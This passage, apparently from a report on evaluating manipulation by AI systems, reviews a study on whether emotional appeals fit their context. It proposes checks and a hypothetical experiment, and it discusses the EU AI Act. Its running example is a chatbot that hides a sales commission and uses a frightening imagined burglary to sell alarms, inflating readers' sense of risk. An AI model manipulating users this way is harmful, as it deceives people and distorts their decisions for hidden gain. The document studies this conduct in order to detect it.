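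Learning of one more burglary should barely change a parent's estimate of the risk. Suppose what the parent knows is equivalent to having watched 1,000 similar homes for a year and seen five burglaries, a rate of 0.5%. If the parent then learns that another home, chosen at random, was burgled, the estimate should rise to 6/1,001, or about 0.6%. A case an advertiser picked because it was frightening should raise the estimate less, since an advertiser who looks hard enough will nearly always find one. An imagined case, such as text S, provides no evidence about the rate. A parent whose estimate rises to 8% after reading it is reacting as if they had heard about roughly 80 more burgled homes.

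A scene can also correct a mistake, as when text S raises a parent's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to the true rate of 0.5%. An evaluator should therefore measure whether a scene moves estimates towards the true rate, as well as how far it moves them.

### Rating whether an appeal is justified

In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, Chen and Eger (2026) had people judge whether emotional appeals fit the facts. They built 1,176 pairs, each with an argument and a short factual context, from British parliamentary debates and a collection of debate topics based on Wikipedia. Language models had written or altered the argument in half of the pairs and the context in half. Five people rated each pair, and Chen and Eger kept the ratings of the three who agreed most.

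The same argument can be justified in one context and not in another. One argument was that animal research should end because of the animals' "agonizing pain, suffering and death". It scored 1 out of 5 when paired with a statement that the animals feel mild discomfort and briefly lose their appetite, and 5 when paired with an account of a test in which researchers pump a product into animals' stomachs until they die. In another pair of examples, about the risks of artificial intelligence, changing "almost any" to "very few" in the context lowered the score from 5 to 1.

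The raters judged four things before giving an overall score. Each coefficient estimates how strongly one of these judgments predicted the overall score when the other three stayed the same.

| Criterion | All appeals | Appeals to fear |
|---|---|---|
| The context logically supports the argument | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| The type of emotion fits the situation | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The strength of the appeal fits how serious the situation is | 0.30 | 0.33 |
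| The appeal is acceptable under social and cultural norms | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Chen and Eger conclude that proportion and social acceptability matter most. But they told the raters to base the overall score on the last three criteria and did not mention logical support, so the low coefficient for logic may partly reflect the instructions. The instructions may also help explain their finding that appeals remain partly justified without logical support. These appeals averaged 2.4 to 2.7, and the guidelines suggested a score of 2 or 3 for a socially acceptable emotion in a context that strongly contradicts the argument.

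A more robust finding is that stronger emotional appeals weren't generally less justified. When two arguments had the same context, the more emotional one received the lower justification score in only 20.7% of 893 comparisons. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat a high fear score as evidence of manipulation.

GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the overall scores poorly, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.35. However, the human raters' scores correlated with each other at only 0.39 on average, even after Chen and Eger dropped the two raters who agreed least, so there may not be a clear right answer for a model to predict.

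The study provides little evidence about plainly worded scenes because of how Chen and Eger selected the arguments. They used GPT-5.4-mini to label each argument's emotional appeal and instructed it to answer "no emotional appeal" when the content was emotional but the language was neutral. The model labeled every argument in the final set as having at least a slight appeal, so a text like S could be included only if the model did not follow this rule. The human raters had no such rule, but their examples of weak and strong appeals differed mainly in wording, from smoking that "affects the body in harmful ways" to smoking as a "brutal killer".

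Raters did see some frightening scenes as context, which they used to judge whether an emotional claim was justified. One described lifeboat crews rescuing children with chemical burns, and others too frozen to walk after 30 hours at sea. In text S, the scene itself is the appeal, so it can't also be the evidence that justifies the appeal. An evaluator could adapt the method by treating text S as the argument, giving raters the burglary rate as context, and telling them that a scene can be an appeal even when it is described in plain words.

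The evaluator would also need to check the facts. Chen and Eger asked raters to rely on the context provided and didn't assess whether it was true or complete. They also let the models that wrote emotional arguments make up personal stories, reasoning that these don't count as additional evidence. But a reader who believes such a story will treat it as evidence, even though it is false.

### Checks for an evaluator

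The accounts suggest six checks, applied here to text S on the quiet street. All the figures are invented.

| Check | What the evaluator needs | Text S on the quiet street |
|---|---|---|
| Is the event real, or clearly imaginary? | The source of the story | Imaginary, which "you" makes fairly clear |
| How common is it? | The rate for that event in similar homes | Burglary: 1 home in 200 a year. Burglary with a child home alone: 1 in 4,000 |
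| Does the fear fit the risk? | Readers' estimates of the risk | They put the risk of burglary at 8%, against a real 0.5% |
| Does the text omit alternatives? | Other ways to reduce the risk | It doesn't mention better locks |
| Is the goal hidden? | The model's instructions and any commission | The commission is hidden |
| Does the effect disappear when the facts contradict it? | An experiment | See below |

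Labeling an imaginary story as hypothetical makes it honest, but Green and Brock's results suggest that the label may not weaken the story's effect. The evaluator should also choose carefully which event's rate to use. If a child is home alone in one burglary in 20, the event in text S is 20 times rarer than burglary in general. The evaluator should also check any promise about the remedy.

Whether the fear fits the risk is the hardest check, because a fear rating of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular probability. A very rare event can deserve some fear if it is bad enough. One way round this is to work out when the recommended action makes sense. Suppose an alarm costs €300 a year and halves the risk of burglary, and a family considers a burglary, including the distress, as bad as losing €15,000. The alarm is worth buying if the yearly risk is above

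300 / (0.5 × 15,000) = 4%.

On the quiet street, where the risk is 0.5%, the alarm saves the family an average of €37.50 a year, far less than it costs. On a street with a 5% risk, it saves €375. A reader on the quiet street who believes the risk is 8% would buy the alarm because of that false belief, even if their reasoning from it is sound.

Omitting alternatives can mislead people even when the danger is real. Suppose better locks cost €10 a year and cut the risk by 30%. On the 5% street, the locks would reduce the risk to 3.5%, which is below the 4% threshold. A family that had fitted them would no longer have good reason to buy the alarm. Text S could therefore make a family's fear proportionate to the risk and still lead them to buy the wrong thing.

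### Testing whether the effect survives the facts

To run the last check, the evaluator could randomly assign people to read text S or the homework version, and then tell different groups different things before asking whether they would buy the alarm. Using separate groups keeps one answer from influencing the next. These results are invented:

| What people learn after reading | Homework version: would buy | Text S: would buy | Effect of the scene |
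|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 20% | 38% | 18 points |
| The chatbot earns a commission | 16% | 31% | 15 points |
| The risk is 0.5%, and what the alarm costs and does | 12% | 24% | 12 points |
| The risk is 5%, and what the alarm costs and does | 34% | 39% | 5 points |

Disclosing the commission makes both groups less willing to buy, but it only reduces the scene's effect from 18 points to 15. So in this example, the effect doesn't depend much on the commission being hidden. That wouldn't make it acceptable to hide the commission, since people may want to know about it anyway.

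Whether a belief that survives the facts is legitimate depends on what those facts support. When people learn that the risk is 5%, the facts favour buying the alarm, and the scene adds only a little. When they learn that it is 0.5%, the scene should stop mattering, but people who read text S are still twice as likely to buy. This is the clearest sign in the example that the scene has impaired people's judgement. If the effect had vanished, text S might have misled people about the risk, but it would have left them able to correct the mistake.

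Even the 12-point effect doesn't prove that text S is manipulative. The text might have made some parents realise how much they value feeling safe, in which case €15,000 is too low an estimate of their loss from a burglary. The evaluator could test this by asking people what they would pay to avoid a burglary, or by offering a refund a month later and seeing whether more of the text S group take it. For 80% power, the evaluator needs about 160 people per group to detect the 12-point effect, and about 1,200 in each of the four groups to detect that it is larger than the 5-point effect.

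Evaluators shouldn't add the results of the six checks into one score. A high score could come from a false story with a disclosed purpose or a true story with a hidden one, and these need different remedies. It's more useful to report the specific problem, such as that a model exaggerates risks, hides commissions or uses the same scene regardless of the danger.

### What EU law covers

The European Union's AI Act sets a higher threshold than these checks. Article 5 prohibits certain uses of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities that stem from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, these bans apply only when the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

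The ban on manipulative techniques covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so it doesn't always require proof of intent. But the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A randomised comparison like the one above could provide evidence on both points.

Significant harm would be harder to show for text S. A family on the quiet street that buys the alarm loses about €260 a year on average, which may not be significant for most households but could be for a poor one. An anxious parent doesn't automatically belong to one of the vulnerable groups in the Act. But the Act also mentions harm to groups. If a million parents on quiet streets read text S instead of the homework version, the invented 18-point effect would sell 180,000 extra alarms and cost those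 families about €47 million a year after subtracting the benefits. Whether many small losses amount to significant harm is a legal question.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk that developers of the most capable models should assess. It focuses mainly on influence over large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it probably wouldn't cover a single misleading conversation about alarms, but it might cover a widely used chatbot that often sold things this way.

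Akbulut and colleagues argue that testing before release should go further than either set of rules. In their view, the process of manipulation harms people by undermining their ability to deliberate, even if nothing bad follows. They also argue for looking for smaller harms on practical grounds, since researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm. An evaluator can offer participants a hypothetical alarm, or a small real choice about a bonus payment, and measure whether a scene makes them choose badly. A model that failed such a test might still be legal, but its developer would have good reason to fix it before release.
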